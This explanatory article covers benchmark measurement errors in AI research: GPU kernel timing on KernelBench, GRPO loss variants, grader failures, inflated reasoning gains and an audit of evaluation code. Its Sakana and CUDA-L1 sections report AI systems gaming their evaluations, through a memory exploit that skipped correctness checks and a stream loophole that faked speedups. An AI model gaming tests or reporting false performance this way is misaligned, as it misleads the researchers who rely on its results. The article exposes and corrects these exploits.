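Some benchmarks limit how long an agent can work, while others time the agent's finished program and base the score on that measurement. Many disputed speed claims concern programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning.

### KernelBench

A kernel is a program that does a calculation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, comes with good general-purpose kernels, but a kernel written for one specific calculation can be faster. Writing one can take an expert weeks, so researchers want language models to do it.

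Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is the usual test of this ability. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (level 3). Each task is a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a faster replacement, typically in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The harness runs both versions on five sets of random inputs. If the outputs match within a tolerance, it calculates

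speedup = time of the PyTorch version / time of the new version

A speedup of 2 means the new version takes half as long, and anything below 1 is a slowdown. The lab calculates speedups only for correct kernels. A model that solves a few easy tasks can therefore have a higher average speedup than one that solves all 250.

Very large speedups can be real. In one task, the PyTorch code multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. It builds the full diagonal matrix and performs every multiplication, including those by zero. Several models wrote kernels that skip the zeros, and these ran more than 12 times as fast as the PyTorch code.

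### Why GPUs are hard to time

When a program launches a GPU kernel, it queues the work and continues without waiting for the GPU to finish. A timer stopped at that point measures only how long it took to queue the work. To time the kernel, the harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, or record timestamps in the queue before and after the kernel.

The first few runs are often slow because the software is still setting up. Later runs can be unrealistically fast because the data are still in the GPU's cache, a small, very fast memory. Harnesses therefore usually do some untimed warm-up runs, then take the median of many timed runs, often clearing the cache between them. GPUs also change their clock speed, for example by slowing down when idle.

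Starting a kernel takes time too. If this overhead is 10 microseconds and two kernels need 2 and 4 microseconds for the calculation, the timer shows 12 and 14, so a kernel that is twice as fast appears only 17% faster. Dozens of KernelBench tasks were small enough for this to matter. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the benchmark, enlarged those tasks so that the calculation would take up most of the measured time. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

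Other programs on the same GPU cause larger errors. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same timing commands alone and with eight sharing each GPU. Sharing made the kernels appear to take 1.5 to 3.2 times as long. It also changed which kernel looked best. In one case, an agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds and its closest rival took 50.3. When 64 agents ran at once without protection, the same kernels were timed at 53.9 and 49.3, so the agent would have kept the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among that agent's candidates. Repeating the measurement doesn't fix this, because sharing tends to make every measurement too long.

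Reserving a GPU for each command avoids the problem but is wasteful. A typical command took 2.6 seconds, of which the timed part was only 0.22 seconds and most of the rest was start-up and compilation. Feng and colleagues built a system that lets commands share a GPU except during the timed part. For kernels longer than 0.1 milliseconds, 95% of measurements were at most 3.9% too long. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not always for choosing between two kernels that differ by 2.6%.

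### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported much lower typical speedups. The new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 over all 250. Speedups of 50 or more occurred for operations such as the diagonal matrix multiplication. So even if every measurement was correct, the announcement emphasized exceptional results.

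Many of the measurements were wrong. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user who tried the system's code found that it ran three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and said Sakana should have been suspicious when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit of this kind. The harness runs the PyTorch version first, and the correct answer stays in the GPU's memory. If the harness then reads the new kernel's output from the same place, it finds the correct answer there, even if the kernel did nothing. An empty kernel takes almost no time, so the harness also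 records an enormous speedup. In a similar error, Chen's TAU-bench harness compared the reference solution with itself.

Sakana knew before the announcement that its system could cheat. It had discarded some results because the kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, but it missed other cases. The company apologized within days, said it had closed many loopholes and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

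A later test suggests that some of the ordinary gains were real. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) re-timed Sakana's published kernels for 40 tasks. On the 20 level 2 tasks, the average speedup was 1.61, almost the same as Sakana's 1.59. On the 20 level 1 tasks, it fell from 1.42 to 1.005. The re-test used a different GPU, which may explain part of the drop. It also excluded tasks that were easy to cheat on, so it doesn't show how the most extreme claims would have fared.

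### Two versions of CUDA-L1

In July 2025, the DeepReinforce team presented CUDA-L1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write faster kernels. The reward was the measured speedup, so training also encouraged the model to exploit any weakness in the timer.

The headline results of *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changed greatly between versions. Its Hugging Face page still shows an early abstract, and the later figures come from the paper itself.

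| Speedup on KernelBench | Early abstract | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the A100, the GPU used in training | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Highest on the A100 | 449 | 120 |
| Average on the H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 |
| Average on the RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.50 |

The later version also gives a median of 1.42 on the A100, which the early abstract left out.

The likely reason for the change is a loophole involving streams, which are separate queues of work on one GPU. Work within a stream runs in order, but different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench timed a new kernel in four steps:

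1. It placed a start mark in the main stream.
2. It ran the model's code.
3. It placed an end mark in the main stream.
4. It waited until the whole GPU had finished.

Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds. If the model's code runs it in a second stream, the main stream has almost nothing to do, and the GPU may reach the end mark after 0.1 milliseconds. The calculation still takes 10 milliseconds, and the harness waits for it in step 4, so the output is correct. But the recorded time is 0.1 milliseconds, which gives an apparent 100-fold speedup.

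Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 kernels in their initial implementation used this loophole, giving an overall 18-fold speedup. They corrected the timer by making the main stream wait for all the other streams before the end mark.

The paper doesn't explicitly attribute the lower headline figure to this correction, but the false 18 is close to the original 17.7. If the other 168 kernels averaged a speedup of about 3, the 82 would have needed an apparent average of about 48 to produce the original figure, which is plausible because the highest reported speedup was 449.

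Other errors may have contributed. A user on the Hugging Face page tested five of the kernels and reported uncleared caches, stored results and poor baselines, as well as the stream problem. After correcting the timing and removing features that PyTorch already offers, the user found speedups below 1.5x. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization problem and added stronger baselines.

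One of the disputed features was CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernels so that the GPU can run them again with less overhead. Anyone can also turn CUDA graphs on for the original PyTorch code. In one example from DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), the model's changes made a network run 3.4 times as fast, but without CUDA graphs the other changes gave no benefit. When Li and colleagues used CUDA graphs in the PyTorch versions as well, the median speedup over all tasks fell from 1.42 to 1.20.

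The corrected average of 3.12 also depends heavily on a few tasks. The kernel with a speedup of 120 adds 0.48 (120/250) to the average by itself. DeepReinforce explains that this kernel checks whether a setting is zero and, if so, skips the whole computation. This may be a valid shortcut for that task, but users can learn little from it about how much faster their own programs would run. The median is a better guide to the speedup on a typical task.

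Some of the later figures are still inconsistent. DeepReinforce's web page gives an average speedup of 3.85 on the H100, while the paper gives 2.39. The two sources agree almost exactly for the other GPUs they both cover.

### Re-timing and the choice of baseline

Li and colleagues added several precautions in response to noisy measurements. They gave each test its own GPU and ran the old and new versions in random order, since whichever runs later may benefit from a warm cache. During training they timed each candidate for 30 minutes. If a speedup exceeded 3x or was more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted the speedup only if the two results differed by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement catches random errors, but if a kernel's work runs outside the timed interval on one GPU, it will do so on the second GPU too.

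Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, used a separate program to re-time every claimed speedup in an isolated process, so that nothing left over from the original test could affect the result. The program used KernelBench's timing function, with a cleared cache, five warm-up runs and 100 timed runs.

They compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines: ordinary PyTorch, the same code optimized by PyTorch's compiler, and earlier timings of the compiled code. The choice of baseline can decide whether a kernel counts as an improvement. For one group of operations, the compiler reduced the time from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A new kernel that took 0.060 milliseconds would be about three times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but slower than the compiled code.

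Under these rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced faster kernels for 22 of 56 level 1 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235x and a maximum of 3.057x. Three other claimed speedups failed the re-timing. These results are far below the speedups first reported for Sakana and CUDA-L1, even though GPT-5.6 is a much newer model. The comparison is loose because the tasks, GPUs and baselines differ.

The largest false speedup in this study was 283x. The task was softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows were so long that a typical correct value was about 0.0000025. Because the harness accepted any error up to 0.01, an output of all zeros would have passed. The kernel had written only 0.3% of its output. The team investigated because no kernel could read and write the required data that quickly. Another faulty softmax kernel had a believable speedup of 1.74x,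 and the team considered it their best result for two days.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the shortest physically possible time for every task. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, so the calculation needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds but can overlap with the calculation. Any measured time below 0.14 milliseconds must be wrong. This check can't detect errors that leave the measured time above that limit.

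Stricter measurement can also reject real improvements. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal wrote their own timing loop, which waited for the GPU to finish and then paused before the next run. The GPU lowered its clock speed during these pauses, so the measurements no longer reflected its normal performance. As a result, they retracted a real speedup. They don't say how large the error was, but the slower clock must have affected the new kernel and the baseline differently, because an equal slowdown would have left the speedup unchanged.

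That was one of ten measurement errors they found over 19 experiments. Two of the errors hid real results. They caught four of the ten by running a handwritten kernel they knew to be good through the whole process. Such a test is useful because people tend to look for errors in surprisingly good results and accept disappointing ones.

Even a correctly measured speedup applies only to the part of the program inside the timer. If an operation takes up a share *s* of a program's running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the total time falls by

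*s* × (1 − 1/σ)

Speeding up one operation by a factor of 1.235 cuts total running time by 7.6% if the operation takes up 40% of that time, but by only 0.6% if it takes up 3%. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal estimate a realistic overall gain of 8.6% for a recommender system but roughly 1% for language models, because language models already spend most of their time in highly optimized kernels.

### Timers in training and agent software

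Software for training language models has similar problems. A reinforcement learning step usually consists mainly of generating rollouts with the model and then using them to update it. Masters and colleagues report that the step timer in Hugging Face's TRL covers only the update, while the one in verl, another popular library, covers the whole step.

Suppose that in both libraries, generating the rollouts takes 80 seconds and the update takes 20. TRL's timer would show 20 seconds and verl's would show 100. Masters and colleagues put the difference at up to five times when generation dominates, which matches this example, but it could be larger if generation took an even greater share of the time. The libraries also count tokens differently, so comparing their reported throughput (tokens processed per second) isn't fair either.

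A third library, OpenRLHF, reportedly took 1,657 seconds for one pass through a set of mathematics problems, compared with 5,189 seconds for an optimized version of TRL. Masters and colleagues include this difference in their catalogue of 37 discrepancies. But the figures come from OpenRLHF's own comparison, which used identical hardware and matching settings, so the gap may largely reflect a real difference in speed and is weaker evidence of inconsistent timing than the step timers are.

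Agent harnesses also differ in which delays they count. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, has two scripts for running the same tasks. According to Masters and colleagues, the two scripts' reported times differ by a fixed wait of at least 30 seconds, plus 5 to 15 seconds for starting the virtual machine. If one agent needs 60 seconds for a task and another needs 120, adding 40 seconds to both reduces the faster agent's advantage from a factor of 2 to 1.6. If only the faster agent's time includes the delay, its lead falls from 60 seconds to 20.

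SWE-bench can run its tests in local containers or on the cloud service Modal. Masters and colleagues say times are systematically longer on Modal, but they give no figure. Someone waiting for an answer cares about the total time, including these delays, but a researcher comparing two agents may want to exclude the time it takes to start a machine. Inspect AI, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute, records working time and waiting time separately, so users can report either or both.

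## GRPO: one training method, several loss calculations

The training libraries with mismatched timers also differ in what they compute. TRL, verl and several others offer GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way to train language models and agents by reinforcement learning. Two researchers who both use "GRPO" may average the loss or handle a crashed grader differently, so the same rollouts can change their models differently.

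### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less computation. PPO normally trains a second network to predict future reward, which takes a lot of computation when the policy is a large language model. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and uses the group's average score in place of that prediction. With this method, DeepSeek raised a small model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of problems.

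If a group of *G* answers gets the scores *R*, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

where std is the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

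Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The loss is

−(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*L*ᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ)

where *L*ᵢ is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and ρ and "clip" work as in PPO. The original version also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, but many later versions leave this out.

### How averaging changes the loss

The factor 1/*L*ᵢ means that GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, then over the answers. The table compares the weight of each token under three rules, for a group with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100.

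| Averaging rule | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer | Long answer's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer first (GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 91% |
| Division by a constant, here 3,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 91% |

The small numbers in the last row don't matter much, because a higher learning rate can make up for them. But the last two rules differ in how they weight tokens from different questions. If another question's answers have 11,000 tokens in total, DAPO's formula gives each of those tokens a hundredth of the weight of a token in this example, while Dr. GRPO gives the tokens of both questions the same weight.

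The original rule penalizes each token of a 100-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 10-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and traces much of it to the wrong answers. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

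### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") to remove this bias. DeepSeek had trained its R1-Zero model to reason through reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspected part of the growth came from the loss.

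They argue for dropping 1/*L*ᵢ on mathematical grounds. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward, which determines how training changes the model, is therefore also a sum over tokens, with no division by the answer's length. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length either, but all five public PPO implementations that the team checked, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, did. The team suspects that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

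Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. If one of eight answers to a hard question is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division only doubles them. GRPO thus gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would otherwise have. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and says that such questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true only of the rare answer. When the group is evenly split, every advantage has a size of 1. When only one answer is correct, that answer gets 2.65, but the seven wrong answers get −0.38 each, so the average size is 0.66.

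The best test of Dr. GRPO compares it directly with GRPO on the same small Qwen model and training questions. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. With Dr. GRPO, the growth leveled off and wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. A second comparison with a Llama model gave a similar result. Both comparisons remove the two divisions together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

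It is less clear that the bias explains R1-Zero's long answers. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with the model it started from on 500 MATH questions. Correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long. A bias that favors long wrong answers should have lengthened the wrong ones more. This isn't a clean test, because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder, and the averages leave out answers that hit the length limit.

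The paper's headline result instead compares Oat-Zero-7B, a model trained with Dr. GRPO, with two models that other teams trained using their own recipes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Oat-Zero-7B solved 13 (43.3%), SimpleRL-Zero-7B solved 8 (26.7%) and PRIME-Zero-7B solved 5 (16.7%). On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, PRIME-Zero scored 3.8 points higher than Oat-Zero. The AIME gaps don't measure the effect of the loss, because the training recipes differed and SimpleRL-Zero used PPO. Masters and colleagues nevertheless attribute the AIME result to the averaging rule alone. They also give the gaps as 7.3 and 15.7 points, although the scores above differ by 16.6 and 26.6.

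### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with a failed reproduction. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained like R1-Zero. The same base model reached only 30% when the DAPO team trained it with plain GRPO. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details, and added five changes to GRPO one after another.

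| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leave answers cut off at the length limit out of the loss | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| + penalize very long answers gradually | 41% |
| + average the loss over all tokens | 42% |
| + replace questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Each score is an average over 32 runs of the test, which removes most of the random variation in the answers. But the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the 1-point gain from the new averaging rule could easily be chance. The team values the rule mainly because it made training more stable and kept answer length under control.

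The row for the averaging rule isolates the loss calculation, at least for one order of changes. The last row changes the data as well. Questions whose answers are all right or all wrong provide no training signal, so the program keeps generating answers until the batch contains only questions with mixed results. Each update then uses more informative questions but may require many more generated answers. Plain GRPO had penalized sound reasoning for being too long, and fixing this produced the 6-point gain in the first step. The simulated robots had the same problem when programs treated running out of time as a failure.

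DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give tokens within a group equal weight, but they weight questions differently because DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation that Dr. GRPO removes.

### Several algorithms under one name

Changing the loss changes the algorithm, so averaging over all tokens gives a different algorithm from averaging within each answer. Neither choice is a mistake, and there may be good reasons for either. The failure is calling both GRPO without saying which one a paper used.

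The choice of loss calculation is often a single setting. According to Masters and colleagues, the April 2026 version of TRL offers four types of loss (grpo, dr_grpo, dapo and bnpo). A separate setting determines whether the ratio ρ is computed for each token or for the whole answer. In verl, another setting switches between averaging the loss over all tokens and summing it within each answer. A paper that says only "we trained with GRPO in TRL" therefore doesn't specify how the loss was calculated.

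Methods with different names can also calculate nearly the same thing. An older method called RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group. Liu and colleagues show that this gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO, multiplied by *G*/(*G* − 1), or 4/3 for a group of four. With a suitable learning rate, the two methods are equivalent in this respect.

How much the choice of loss matters depends on the research question. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a simple test with two actions that are equally good on average. REINFORCE, the standard textbook algorithm, showed no preference, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action the model was more likely to choose at the start. A researcher could mistake this drift for learning. However, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased loss to repeat an experiment on the roles of correct and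 incorrect answers and found the same trends.

### When a grader crashes during training

GRPO compares every answer with its group, so a grading failure on one answer affects the others. Suppose three answers in a group of four score 1, 1 and 0, and grading fails on the fourth. The table shows each answer's difference from the group average, before division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Error counts as 0 | Error left out | If the fourth answer was really correct |
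|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Second (correct) | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Third (wrong) | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| Fourth (error) | −0.50 | – | +0.25 |
| Group average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Counting the error as zero strengthens the training signal for the correct answers and weakens it for the wrong one. If the fourth answer was correct, the model also learns to avoid it. The effect can be worse when all the other answers are correct. Such a group should provide no training signal, but a single false zero makes its results look mixed, so DAPO's filter would keep it.

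Masters and colleagues read the code of many training libraries and found several different treatments:

- **Zero.** Verifiers, as mentioned for SWE-bench, counts many errors as zeros. One of verl's grading modules gives zero when grading times out. So does open-r1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, when the container that runs the model's code fails.
- **Left out.** The library rllm drops episodes that contain no valid rollout, but doesn't record the number it dropped in the data it passes on to training.
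- **Missing value.** TRL and ms-swift mark a missing score as "not a number" and then add up the scores that are available.

The third approach may not always leave the error out. It works as intended if an answer has several graders and one fails. If the only grader fails, the sum function has nothing to add and returns zero. Unless other code catches this case, TRL would then treat the answer just as Verifiers does.

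Neither rule is always right. An answer deserves a zero if its code runs forever and makes the grader time out, but not if a server went down while it was waiting to be graded. Masters and colleagues based these findings on reading code and did not train models under both rules to compare the results. The damage presumably depends on how often graders fail, which is another reason to record the number of failures.

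### When generation and training disagree

Most training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the loss and update the model. The ratio ρ is supposed to compare the new policy with the one that generated the answer. It does so correctly only if both programs use the same tokens and, given the same weights, assign them the same probabilities.

The generating and training programs don't always process the same tokens. Masters and colleagues describe verl users who trained Qwen3-4B on long conversations. The training program inserted an empty "thinking" block into the model's earlier replies that had not been there during generation. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the markers that identify the model's own text by tens of tokens. The program could then reward or punish the model for text that came from a user or a tool.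 Six users reproduced the problem.

Probabilities can differ even if the tokens match. Many systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits, and the generator and the training program round at different points. Suppose the generator picks a token with a probability of 50%, but the training program calculates 45% for the same model. The ratio should start at 45/50 = 0.9. If the training program also recalculates the old probability, the ratio becomes 45/45 = 1, which hides the mismatch without correcting it.

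There is good evidence that such mismatches exist. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, which Masters and colleagues cite, documents them for models with identical weights, and developers have built tools to detect them. The evidence on their effect is weaker. One OpenRLHF user found that reward curves diverged between two versions of vLLM with the same seed. But tiny numerical differences can grow during any reinforcement learning run, so this doesn't show that either version trains worse models. Other failures are clearer. The generator returned empty answers in one report and garbage in another, and training continued both times.

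### Reasoning gains in repeated tests

In early 2025, many teams reported that reinforcement learning had greatly improved small models' mathematical reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested these models with one evaluation library, the same type of hardware and settings suited to each model. It averaged results over ten runs on the small AIME and AMC competition sets and three on larger benchmarks.

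The original teams had used very different procedures. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs on AIME, the team behind the DeepScaleR model averaged 16, and Liu and colleagues relied on a single run. Such choices matter a lot on a test of 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points.

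The table shows the results for several models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
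| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement and considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

They also point out that the gains on AIME 2024 lie within the range of the starting model's results. If that range comes from single runs, this test is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. FastCuRL leads by 7.6 points, or 3.7 standard errors, and STILL-3 by 6.0 points, or 2.6 standard errors, so neither lead looks like luck on these 30 problems. But STILL-3's lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, so it may be weak evidence of better mathematics in general.

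Models that started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, did show significant gains, but smaller ones than reported. The next table compares the published scores of Oat-Zero-7B, the model trained with Dr. GRPO, with the new scores. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 20.7 → 28.0 |
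| MATH500 | 50.6 → 80.0 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Minerva | 9.9 → 30.1 | 17.3 → 34.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.6 → 41.0 | 29.0 → 43.8 |

The average gain fell from 25.2 to 13.6 points. On AIME 2024, the gain shrank mainly because the trained model's score dropped by 15.3 points. The published score is almost five standard deviations above the new average, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, and differences in settings probably contributed. On the other three benchmarks, the trained model did about as well as before or better, and the gain shrank because the starting model scored much higher. On AIME 2025, the trained model scored 8.8% and the starting model 8.7%.

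### Baselines that were too low

Liu and colleagues had already noticed that their starting model's score depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% across five benchmarks with the template used for R1-Zero, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 38.2% with only the question. After training, it averaged 51.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the score by 51.4, 24.9 or 13.2 points, depending on the prompt used for the "before" score. With a poor template, much of the apparent learning is the model recovering an ability it already had.

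Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of seven popular papers in 2025. In most of them, the starting models' scores were well below those in official releases or standardized tests. Some trained models even scored lower than a properly measured starting model. (Prabhu also worked on the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which supplied some of the comparison scores, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.)

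One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points from a starting score of about 49%, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting score at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain from random rewards to about 6 points.

But that calculation combines a "before" score from one setup with an "after" score from another. A better setup might raise both scores and leave the gain unchanged. Settling this requires testing both models with the same setup, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers so that others can do so. Their critique shows that the evidence for the reported gains was weak, but it doesn't show how large the true gains were.

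The surprising results may also be specific to certain models. *Spurious Rewards* reported that its false rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates such conflicting findings to how well the starting model already fits the task.

Software bugs weakened another set of baselines. Developers usually train a reasoning model first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then with reinforcement learning. Several papers reported that mixing the two works better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found two bugs in the software behind many of the SFT baselines. The first affected batches too large for the available memory, which programs process in pieces before adding up the results. In one configuration, the DeepSpeed library silently dropped the middle pieces, which also affected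 TRL and OpenRLHF because they build on DeepSpeed. The second bug, in OpenRLHF, gave the losses of different mini-batches the wrong weights.

With both bugs fixed, the usual two-stage method beat every mixed method in the comparison. It led by 22.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks. The dropped pieces accounted for most of the baseline's lost performance, and the wrong weights accounted for a smaller part. A version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning also beat the mixed methods on mathematics and used less computation.

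## How often scores hide these choices: audits of code, papers and verdicts

Researchers usually write up a benchmark because something went wrong with it, so individual cases can't show how common hidden choices are. Several teams have instead applied a fixed set of questions to whole collections of code, papers, tasks or rollouts. Some of these collections are small or hand-picked, and the percentages reported are of different things.

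### Fifty repositories

Masters and colleagues did the broadest audit of evaluation code, reading 50 public repositories to see how they handle failed runs. They downloaded the code in April 2026 and recorded the exact version and lines behind each finding. The sample contains 8 harnesses and scaffolds related to SWE-bench, 15 libraries for training models by reinforcement learning, 13 general evaluation tools, 8 benchmarks for tasks such as web browsing and machine learning research, and 6 others, mostly for tool use.

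A repository qualified if its developers had worked on it in the past year, it produced a number that a paper might cite, and it contained the code that turns individual results into that number. Popularity was not a criterion, and the repositories ranged from about 150 GitHub stars to more than 40,000.

The audit looked for seven patterns:

1. An error in the reward calculation becomes a zero, which then looks like a genuine failure.
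2. A training library discards a whole group of rollouts because they all got the same reward.
3. The program saves a result only if the run ends normally, so interrupted attempts disappear.
4. The average covers only the attempts that reached the last step, and nobody records how many didn't.
5. One failed tool call late in a rollout makes the program throw away the earlier turns as well.
6. A judging model gives an unreadable verdict, and the code substitutes a fixed score.
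7. Developers train a new model on rollouts that a faulty grader passed, so the grader's errors carry over to the new model.

These patterns can raise or lower scores. Scoring an error as zero usually lowers a score, while leaving unfinished attempts out of the average usually raises it.

Each repository then got a grade from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Meaning | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A failure can visibly change the number that a paper would cite | 11 |
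| 2 | At least one pattern is present, and readers can't tell from the published results | 31 |
| 1 | The code logs failures but doesn't count them by category | 9 |
| 0 | The code reports all failures beside the score | 0 |

The listings add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals appears twice, with a 3 for one of its tests and a 1 for the rest.

MT-Bench, which got a 3, tests chat models by having a judging model rate their answers. A script searches the judge's text for a number in square brackets. If it finds none, it records −1, and a second script removes every −1 before averaging. Suppose the judge rates 100 answers and the 90 readable ratings average 8.0. If the other ten answers deserved an average of 5.0, the correct result is 7.7, but the script outputs 8.0 with no sign that ten ratings are missing. This does little harm if unreadable verdicts occur at random, but it can change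 a ranking if one model's answers lead to them more often than another's.

The test in simple-evals that got a 3 is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. A judging model labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the script counts an unreadable label as "not attempted". One reported score, "accuracy given attempted", is the number of correct answers divided by the number attempted. If a model gives 30 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones and declines 60 questions, it scores 75%. If the labels for five of the incorrect answers are unreadable, the score rises to 86% (30 of 35). Readers can tell from the score's name that declined questions don't count, but not that some questions are left out because of grading errors.

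### How far the finding reaches

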